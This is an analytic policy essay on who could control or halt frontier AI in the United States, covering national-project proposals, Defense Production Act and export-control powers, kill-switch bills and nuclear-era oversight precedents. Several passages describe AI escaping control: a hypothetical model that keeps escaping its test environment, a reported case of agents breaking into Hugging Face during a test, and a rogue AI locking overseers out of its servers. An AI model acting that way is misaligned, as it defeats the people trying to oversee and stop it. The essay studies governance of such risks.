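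The break-ins and leaks of 2026 make good security at several companies look harder to achieve than Davidson and Hadshar assume. But Anthropic postponed training its next models that year, which is weak evidence that companies can slow down without a merger. It was one company delaying for two months, and its rivals did not have to follow.

They also reject the argument that a merger is coming anyway. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If developing a frontier model cost $100 billion and customers would pay $250 billion for such models, two companies could split the sales and both profit. The government can get involved through contracts, as it does with weapons makers. A company that pulls far ahead doesn't have to become a monopoly either, because the law could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

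Davidson and Hadshar think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well the government designs either. A president could get less power from a single project with published budgets and outside inspectors than from five companies too frightened to refuse White House requests.

### Objections to the race and to the secrecy

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, opposes the contest with China to build AGI, which he calls a "suicide race". In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), a response to the commission, he argues that an AI better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself rapidly, and that nobody knows how to control such a system. He wants the United States to build "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that strengthen particular fields such as medicine and defence.

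Tegmark overstates his case when he claims a scientific consensus and accuses the commission of fraud, because experts still disagree about how likely a loss of control is. But his objection does point to a weakness in the commission's wording, which commits the programme to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. That goal gives the programme's leaders no obvious reason to stop if the danger proves greater than expected. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept it going at full speed after they learned that Germany had no bomb.

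Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, accept the need for a large AI programme but prefer the Apollo programme as a model. Apollo was public and civilian, and it produced technology for many uses. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare, 2025), they argue that democracy depends on spreading power, and that a secret, military AI project would concentrate it among a few people.

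Secrecy could also make people distrust AI. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet lost public support partly because people associated it with weapons. Accidents and high costs also hurt nuclear power, so the comparison is only suggestive. They also warn that a contest to build infrastructure would favor China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

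Under an Apollo-style programme, Washington would fund education, safety research, shared data and energy, while companies and universities did much of the work. Congress would approve the money openly, avoiding the secret funding that did most to weaken it during the Manhattan Project. But this approach leaves open who should control a model that turns out to be as dangerous as Aschenbrenner expects.

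### An international project, a listed company and regulation

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he labels work in progress, MacAskill tentatively favours limiting American control by sharing it within a coalition of democracies. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite communications network. The coalition's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project and pay one or more companies to develop the models.

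The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as how to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. To pass one, the United States would need about 15 percentage points more of the vote and the support of at least five other founders, though it could block any major decision alone.

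Besides votes, MacAskill proposes safeguards against an American government that tries to take everything once AGI exists. The data centres would have kill switches that leaders of every founding country could use, and half of the centres would be outside the United States. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that no government could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

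The plan constrains the United States better than it constrains the president. Governments normally send executive officials to vote in such bodies, so the president would probably control the American votes. Congress would approve the treaty and fund the project, but it would need to pass a separate law to influence those votes afterwards. MacAskill worries that the project could be bureaucratic and could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. It is also unclear why the United States would agree to the plan, although he argues that allies could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips.

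The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would rather keep AGI in private hands. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. Foreign governments that bought shares would get votes and profits, which might make them less eager to race or sabotage. The American government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or tax them specially. Some data centres might be abroad, where Washington would find it hard to seize them.

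Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than a national project, which would leave out nearly 96 percent of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. An American project scores about 0.96 even if all Americans have equal influence, while worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and the calculation treats a company share as equivalent to a citizen's vote. His better argument is that the owner and the government would each have a veto, so neither could act alone.

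Anthropic's public listing moved the industry closer to Bostrom's model, but the company's experience also shows the model's weakness. Within days of a contract dispute, the administration nearly cut Anthropic off from much of its business without nationalising anything. Bostrom hopes that rich and influential shareholders would defend a company against such pressure, but they might also urge it to give in to protect the share price. He also concedes that if AI advances very fast, key decisions will depend on the judgement of a few people in the company and the government, possibly including the president.

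Regulated private development requires the fewest new institutions. Companies own the models and decide how to use them, and Congress writes the rules. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government prepare thresholds for AI that automates AI research. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing models. They are not sure that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, and they want to avoid any regulator that officials could easily misuse.

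This approach gives a president less direct power than a merger would, but he might still choose the regulators. It also does the least to address theft and racing. It is the easiest option to reverse, which matters because even careful advocates of the others call their conclusions tentative.

### Which safeguards would bind a president

If the government did create a single project, it could adopt the seven safeguards that Hastings-Woodhouse developed from interviews with specialists. She designed them mainly to prevent AI from getting out of control, so many of them would inform a president without restraining him.

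| Safeguard | Effect on a president |
|---|---|
| Reports of dangerous abilities, with protected channels for dissent | Informs him, and restrains him only if staff can also tell Congress |
| Rules for pausing | Lets him order a halt, but also lets staff start one |
| A board with legal authority | Can stop him from going ahead |
| Internal auditors and a separate risk team | Produces evidence that others could use against him |
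| A division that studies rivals and plans for crises | Advises him |
| Technology for verifying international agreements | Restrains him if he or a predecessor has signed one |
| Limits on AI that automates research | Restrains him through the board |

The reporting system would use urgent messages like those that warn presidents of national security threats. In its first year, the presidential warning system cut the average time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Reports would go to the board, chosen executive officials, and the project's own auditors and risk team, but not to Congress. Adding a few legislators would have little downside and would let them learn about a dangerous model without waiting for a whistleblower.

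The pause rules would make it easier to stop than to continue. Any technical employee could halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production, though more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. The president could also order a halt. To continue, the technical teams would have to show the board that a model was safe before starting to train it, before the later stages of training, before using it inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time.

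This arrangement suits AI development better than the nuclear model does, because a president could prevent a training run on his own but could not force one to go ahead.

The board is the only one of the seven safeguards that could directly overrule the president, but only if Congress gave it binding authority by statute. An advisory board created by executive order would last only as long as he wanted. Even a statutory board would be weak if he could dismiss its members at will and appoint replacements who agreed with him. The statute would also have to cover how the government uses finished models, because a board of safety experts might correctly find that a model is under control and approve it for an agency. The agency could then use it to pursue the president's critics.

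A president might ignore the board, since the guards and managers at the data centres would work for him. MacAskill's kill switches and divided weights address this because they don't depend on his obedience. Hastings-Woodhouse, however, wants the data centres cut off from outside networks to keep out spies, which she says would rule out remote shutdown. Even the president's order to stop would have to go through a designated person inside, and anyone abroad or in Congress who held a remote switch would be unable to use it. A physical switch at the site might solve the problem, provided that the president could not dismiss the person who held it.

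## Emergency powers over AI companies

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, a statute written for nuclear technology, within a year of Hiroshima. By July 2026 lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, which left it subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A president who wants to command an AI company therefore has to rely on laws that Congress wrote for steel mills, sanctions and arms exports.

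### The Defense Production Act

Three parts of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, remain in force. Title I lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them first, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Title III lets him offer loans, purchase commitments and subsidies, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. He could use Title III to help pay for a data centre, but not to force anyone to build one.

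Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but another president could issue a similar one.

The legal basis for priority orders is firm because the Pentagon uses them routinely, including for software. The power to allocate is much less certain because the government has barely used it since rationing copper and aluminium during the Korean War.

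The DPA helps a president get things made or delivered, but nothing in it plainly lets him forbid a company to train or release a model. He might try to stop a training run by allocating the company's chips to someone else, but to control distribution in the civilian market he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting the defence need would otherwise seriously disrupt civilian supplies. He also cannot use the DPA to take over a laboratory. The original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

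### Three demands on Anthropic

Hegseth's threat shows how much depends on what the government asks for. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between demands that newspapers tended to treat as one.

The government could have used an ordinary priority order to demand the standard version of Claude before other customers got it, and Anthropic would have had little ground to refuse. But the Pentagon already had access to Claude, so the dispute was not about faster delivery.

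Hegseth wanted Claude without the contract terms that ruled out two military uses. The legal question is whether those terms are part of the product. The government could argue that the model's weights and abilities stay the same and only the conditions of sale change. This argument is helped by the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that it sells no unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government was demanding a new product. The DPA regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause gives the government the slightly stronger argument.

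The most extreme demand would be for Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily make. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a company's training choices count as expression, which no court has settled.

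Rozenshtein compares this demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The FBI relied on a law that only fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the DPA expressly authorises compulsion, so the government would start with a stronger case against Anthropic.

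Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, and no court has ruled on any of these demands. This uncertainty gives the government leverage. Refusing a DPA order can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat changed Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic did not give in, but a company with less money or conviction might have.

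### An Act that keeps expiring

The DPA has always had an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. Most of it lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress has since extended it three times, most recently in the law that temporarily funds the government at the start of the 2027 budget year. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of that law, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, the extension ends with that funding, by 11 December 2026. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another short extension as one of the likelier outcomes for the expiring programmes.

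A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the DPA until September 2031 and narrow Title I. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed by the bill's sponsor, Warren Davidson, would add H.R. 7688 to the annual defence bill. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), is dated 25 February, the day after Hegseth threatened Anthropic, though a bill of that length must have been in preparation for some time.

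The bill would require orders under Title I to be "necessary" for national defence, while current law requires only that they be "necessary or appropriate". It would limit the powers to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president could control a material's distribution in the civilian market for only a year, plus 180 days if he told Congress the extension was essential.

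These limits are weaker than they look. The president declares national emergencies himself, so he could meet the main new condition by declaring one. The bill also puts that condition in the subsection about controlling the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service thinks the condition could restrict Title I generally, but a court might decide that it doesn't apply to ordinary orders to a single company. The bill's original text would also let agencies waive regulations to buy critical technologies faster. If AI counts as a critical technology, officials might waive the rule that lets a company reject an order for something it doesn't sell.

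### Export controls and sanctions

In June the administration used a peacetime trade law to bar foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June was an "is informed" notice, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can issue such a notice without public consultation and keep it secret. It had often used these notices to block chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

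The legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user only sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that access is equivalent to a release because users can distill the model by training another one on its answers. But the rules on releasing code to foreigners exempt a program's machine-readable form, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

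*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that members did not think existing law already covered such access.

The order applied to foreigners, so even if it was lawful, it was not a general veto. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationality. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving Americans.

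The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 also requires a foreign connection. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could use this power to stop a developer from selling access to a hostile government, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. A broad reading might cover a developer with foreign shareholders. But IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials", which may include what a model writes, so the Harvard Law Review considers it an even weaker basis for the June order than the export rules.

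The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read large powers into IEEPA's general wording. In February 2026 it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which he had based on the Act's grant of power to "regulate" imports. Rozenshtein connects that ruling with the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any power of great economic importance that it delegates. A president who claimed that a sanctions law let him license every frontier model would face the same objection.

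### Declared emergencies and the steel mills

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring a national emergency. The Act itself gives the president no power over companies, but a declaration lets him use powers in more than a hundred other statutes, none of which mentions AI. He has to name the powers he is using and renew the emergency each year. The Communications Act might come closest to letting him shut AI down, since it allows him to close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. No court has decided whether a data centre is such a facility.

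If no statute applies, a president could claim inherent power under the Constitution. The leading case against such a claim is Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer. In April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, without relying on any statute. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no such power.

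Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has guided courts ever since. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his actions, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, which counted heavily against Truman.

A president who seized an AI laboratory would have a similar problem, because Congress has never authorised such a seizure. Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse in 1953, which suggests that it did not want presidents to have a general power of seizure. But there was no AI industry then, so government lawyers could argue that Congress has never taken a position on seizing AI laboratories.

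Youngstown would protect an AI company less well than it protected the steelmakers. Truman held the mills for eight weeks before the Court ruled, and the owners then got them back. An AI laboratory's most valuable asset is the file containing its model's weights, and officials could copy it on the first day. A court might order them to delete the copy, but the company would have trouble checking that they had.

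### Orders and requests in 2026

Most of what the White House did about AI companies in 2026 was not an exercise of any of these powers.

| Measure | Date | What it requires of officials | What it requires of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | Create classified tests and a review of up to 30 days | Nothing |
| Memorandum NSPM-11 | 5 June | Give national security staff wide access to frontier models | Nothing |
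| Commerce Department letter | 12 June | Enforce it | Deny foreigners access to two models |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Nothing | Nothing that a court would enforce |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Report within 120 days | Nothing |

Executive Order 14409 lets the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify for its voluntary review. Trump withdrew an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against China. That draft asked developers for up to 90 days of access, compared with 30 in the final version, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The final order states that its review provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing, but it does not explain what happens to a company that declines to take part.

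The order also has practical gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could refuse, that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and that the order relies on money Congress had already approved for other work. NSPM-11 is firmer because it directs the president's own subordinates. It tells the national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models, make sure they are reliable and controllable, and work with companies on protecting data centres.

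The Accord calls for internal controls, a company team to check them, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors. Its single-page text suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force coordinates agencies and has no announced power over companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and one of his deputies is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. It may cover whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Justice Department added its own task force on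 5 November to work with Clayton against foreign interference and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its prosecutors have legal powers, but they can use them only against people suspected of breaking existing laws.

A "voluntary" government request now carries more weight because AI developers have reason to think that a command may follow if they refuse. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, officials first asked Anthropic to repair a weakness in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and sent the June letter only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other public models shared it. The letter arrived ten days after Trump had signed an order disclaiming mandatory licences.

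The Accord also created a legal risk that a president could use. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The DPA's section on voluntary agreements has a remedy. Trump used it in June to let munitions makers cooperate in ways that might otherwise break competition law, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) shows that this section is one of the few that never expire. A president might therefore be able to make a joint slowdown lawful without being able to order one, although nobody has tested whether an Act about expanding production covers an agreement to slow down.

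### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count showing that Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. From January, Democrats will control committees, subpoenas and the legislative agenda.

Democrats will find it easier to investigate than to legislate. Trump can veto any bill, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats also disagree about whether to license AI companies, charter them like banks or make them liable for harm, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Even before the new Congress meets, House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. The companies don't have to comply, but a committee chair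 can follow up with a subpoena.

The DPA may give the new Democratic majority its best opportunity, because Trump needs Congress to renew the law and can't keep it in force with a veto. If the outgoing Congress passes only another short extension, Democrats could demand limits on Title I, or rules for its use against AI companies, in return for the next one. But arms makers depend on the law during a conflict with Iran, so Democrats may not want to let it lapse for long.

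### Emergencies without an end

Presidents have usually gained emergency powers over dangers that could end, such as wars and strikes. The danger from AI may last as long as people have copies of the models, and developers release new ones every few months. A president could truthfully tell Congress every year that the threat had grown, so the emergency could become permanent even if the president acted in good faith.

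Some evidence already supports this worry. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. In 2019 Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign threats to information technology, and those threats have no obvious end either. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime tool into a general-purpose one by widening the meaning of national defence. They have recently used the act for medical supplies, clean energy, minerals and natural gas.

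Some emergency measures end quickly. The administration lifted the June export controls within weeks. Rozenshtein had expected both sides to want a quick settlement, because a long ban on a leading model could reduce confidence in the whole industry. Measures that cost a lot of money probably create pressure to end them. Secret reporting duties and powers to vet employees are the most likely to stay, because they impose almost no burden that voters can see.

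A president can keep a power more easily when Congress must act to end it than when it expires without renewal. To end a declared emergency, Congress must pass a resolution that the president can veto, so he can keep the emergency going with the support of 34 senators. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it 53 times, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a power will end, but each renewal gives legislators a chance to ask what the president did with the power.

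### When no law fits the danger

Others worry that the government has too little power. Suppose an American company is training a model that keeps escaping its test environment, and the company refuses to stop. Only Americans work on the project, and the company has no customers yet. Export controls don't apply, because no foreigner has access. The Defense Production Act is for getting things produced, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only where there is a foreign interest, and Youngstown makes a seizure legally risky. Prosecutors could act once somebody had committed a crime, but that might be too late.

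If an AI model were already attacking a power grid, a president would probably cut off its data centre first and argue about the law afterwards, and judges might well forgive him. The gap in legal authority matters most in the weeks before such an attack, when an order to stop would do the most good.

In support of new legislation, a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that escapes human control. Another supporter, Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian legislators that governments should build the technical, institutional and legal ability to halt AI development before they decide whether to use it, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

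The fear of permanent emergency and the fear of a powerless government both arise from the lack of a law that fits. Without one, a worried administration may act anyway. In June the administration stretched an export rule, gave the public no explanation, set no standard for other models and reportedly had no plans to treat similar ones the same way. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department may have no alternative to such private, one-off orders unless the government accepts broader safety rules. A law that let a president stop a dangerous model, and specified when he could do so, could therefore leave him with less discretion than he has now.

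### Proposals to halt or slow development

The most detailed bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It would require large developers to maintain the technical means to slow or shut down their models, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down those models. Other proposals would act earlier or more broadly.

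| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Trigger | Limit or reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Covers only companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model |
| Dario Amodei's plan | A federal regulator | Tests find an unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Outside testers, with protection against favouritism |
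| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Depends on the final bill | Pre-release audit against federal standards | Independent auditors |
| Representative Yassamin Ansari's pause | Congress | None, since it would begin at once | Congress would have to set one |

The figures for the Kill Switch Act come from TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* and Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Ansari's proposal has no details yet because she made it in a social media post the day after the election, quoted in MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Trump would almost certainly veto her proposal, since he has said he is "100% in favor" of advanced AI. The Kill Switch Act has better prospects because it has sponsors from both parties.

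The bill's numerical trigger is hard for an official to abuse, because someone has to count the deaths or damage, but it may come too late. Tom's Hardware describes the bill as covering harm by deployed models. If that is right, the bill might not have applied in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Amodei's trigger, "unacceptable risk", can apply before anyone gets hurt, but it is a judgement, and an administration that disliked a company could be tempted to make that judgement too easily.

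The bill's penalty would also fall harder on smaller companies than on larger ones. Defying a shutdown order would bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company at the bill's threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the maximum fine would be almost 15 times that revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about 15 percent of revenue, and a determined chief executive might decide to pay it.

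Some critics oppose any such switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes the kind of scenario that inspires the bill, in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. A legal order would be useless at that point, so the bill's requirement to build and maintain a working mechanism matters more than the department's power to order its use. An enemy would also want to attack a mechanism that can shut down a widely used model, so developers would have to guard it as carefully as the model's weights.

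Letting officials act early would be safer if their orders expired quickly. For example, an official might be allowed to halt a model on suspicion, but only for 14 days unless a judge or an independent panel saw the test results and agreed to extend the order. A mistaken order would then cost the company two weeks of sales. By contrast, the House bill on the Defense Production Act would allow 18 months of control over a civilian market, which is longer than a leading AI laboratory could expect to stay ahead of freely available models.

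## Checks inherited from the nuclear era and their AI counterparts

If officials may halt an AI model on suspicion, someone outside their chain of command must be able to judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. Congress faced a similar problem after 1945, when few legislators knew anything about nuclear weapons, and it set up a powerful committee and a civilian commission. Engineers later added locks to the weapons, and reformers have tried for half a century to require a second person's consent to a first strike. Most ideas for restraining a president's use of AI resemble one of these checks.

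### Congress's own nuclear experts

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. Section 15(b) required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about the commission's work, and sent the committee every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department to do the same for its own nuclear work and told all other agencies to supply any nuclear information the committee requested.

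These rights gave the committee knowledge that other legislators lacked. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but learned the number and location of the country's nuclear weapons only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004).

The committee could also act on what it knew. It employed about 20 people when the law limited most committees to ten. Members of both chambers sat together, so the House and Senate rarely had competing nuclear bills to reconcile. From 1951, the Commission had to lay certain decisions, such as sharing secret data with another country, before the committee for 30 days, which gave the committee a chance to block them. When the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information in the 1950s on the grounds that he was also Eisenhower's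 confidential adviser, the committee fought him until he left. It confirmed his successor only after the nominee had promised to run the Commission the way the committee's members wanted.

But the committee mostly used its power to get more nuclear technology. One scholar credited it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals, and with nearly all of the civilian reactor programme. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, had so much influence over the committee that it shocked Symington. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress voted to abolish it the following year.

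The committee was a real check on the executive branch, but it did little to limit the president's power over the bomb. Section 15(b) gave it no say in when he could use nuclear weapons. The committee also settled many questions in private negotiations with the executive, and the rest of Congress usually followed its lead because few other members knew much about the subject. Some of the power that presidents lost therefore went to 18 legislators rather than to Congress as a whole.

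Rozenshtein wants Congress to build its own expertise on AI. He would hire more AI specialists at the Congressional Research Service and restore the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised legislators on technical questions until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. He would also give judges technical training and access to court-appointed experts. He doubts that this would be enough, because Congress and the courts might understand AI and still defer to the president.

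The history of the Joint Committee supports his doubt. The Congressional Research Service notes that both congressional intelligence committees have had the same right to be "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s, yet the commission that investigated the attacks of September 2001 called intelligence oversight "dysfunctional". An expert office that can only give advice would be weaker still. Congress can't copy the Joint Committee's blocking power, because the Supreme Court struck down such legislative vetoes in 1983. But it could require regular authorisation by law for the riskiest federal AI programmes, as it did for all of the Commission's activities from 1963.

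An AI committee might be less prone to promoting the technology it oversees, because AI affects the work of nearly every other committee, so their members would be less willing to defer to it. Term limits would also help. The Joint Committee had none, and its members gave up no other committee seat to serve on it, so few left.

### Overruled on the hydrogen bomb

The 1946 Act also gave the Commission a panel of nine outside scientists, the General Advisory Committee. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet nuclear test, the panel met under Robert Oppenheimer to consider a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The members present unanimously advised against it, and the commissioners voted three to two against it. The Joint Committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed for it.

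Truman asked the secretaries of state and defence and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, for a recommendation. He met them on 31 January 1950, listened to Lilienthal's reservations, and approved the work within minutes.

Truman was entitled to reject this advice, and he may have been right to, because the Soviet Union was already working on its own hydrogen bomb. The case still shows that the Commission's independence did little to constrain the president on a decision this large. The law protected the commissioners from dismissal at will, but nothing required the president to publish their objections or answer them. The debate was also almost entirely secret, so voters had no chance to weigh the arguments.

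The Joint Committee, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, was pushing the president towards a bigger arsenal. DiPippa's *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution* describes a book that William Borden, a lawyer, wrote shortly after the Second World War. Borden argued that a nuclear war could start at any moment and be over in hours, so the president should always have the powers that normally come only with a declared war. By the time of the hydrogen-bomb debate, Borden was running the committee's staff. In 1953 he wrote the letter accusing Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent, which led the government to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance. Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb, so future advisers could see the risk of opposing a weapon that powerful people wanted.

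For AI, Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general with technical staff and clearance to examine classified systems. He worries that the agencies it inspects would capture the office. Dismissal is a more immediate danger, since Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in a single night in January 2025. Congress could try to protect the inspector general from dismissal, as it protected the atomic energy commissioners, but the Supreme Court has become much more sympathetic to presidents who want to fire officials. Rozenshtein traces this change to a 2020 case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in which the majority adopted the position of a lone 1988 dissent. A commission modeled on the 1946 Atomic Energy Commission might therefore not survive a court challenge.

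Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies would resemble the scientific panel more closely. They could see a model's failures before its release, and the president couldn't fire them. But they would monitor the companies rather than the White House. If they reported only to the executive branch, the president would learn more about the models but Congress wouldn't. The companies could also soften the reports before anyone else read them.

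The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work, has a better procedure for dissent. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can take the case to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar process for a government AI project, in which a stand-in could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. General Groves could not have held Szilard's petition for weeks under a rule like this, although Truman could still have ignored it.

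### Locks that the president can open

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon to keep it from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable themselves after a few wrong attempts. The Joint Committee's most useful act of restraint was probably to press for these locks, which its members did after touring European bases in 1960 and finding American weapons thinly guarded. Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in 1962.

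The two-person rule protects against a single rogue or confused insider. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know the job well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both.

As far as the public knows, no American has ever fired a nuclear weapon without authority. That was also true before the locks existed, and the Navy's submarine missiles had none throughout the Cold War, so we cannot infer from this record how much the locks helped. They do not restrain a president, because his launch order contains the codes that open them. They strengthened his command by making subordinates less able to act alone.

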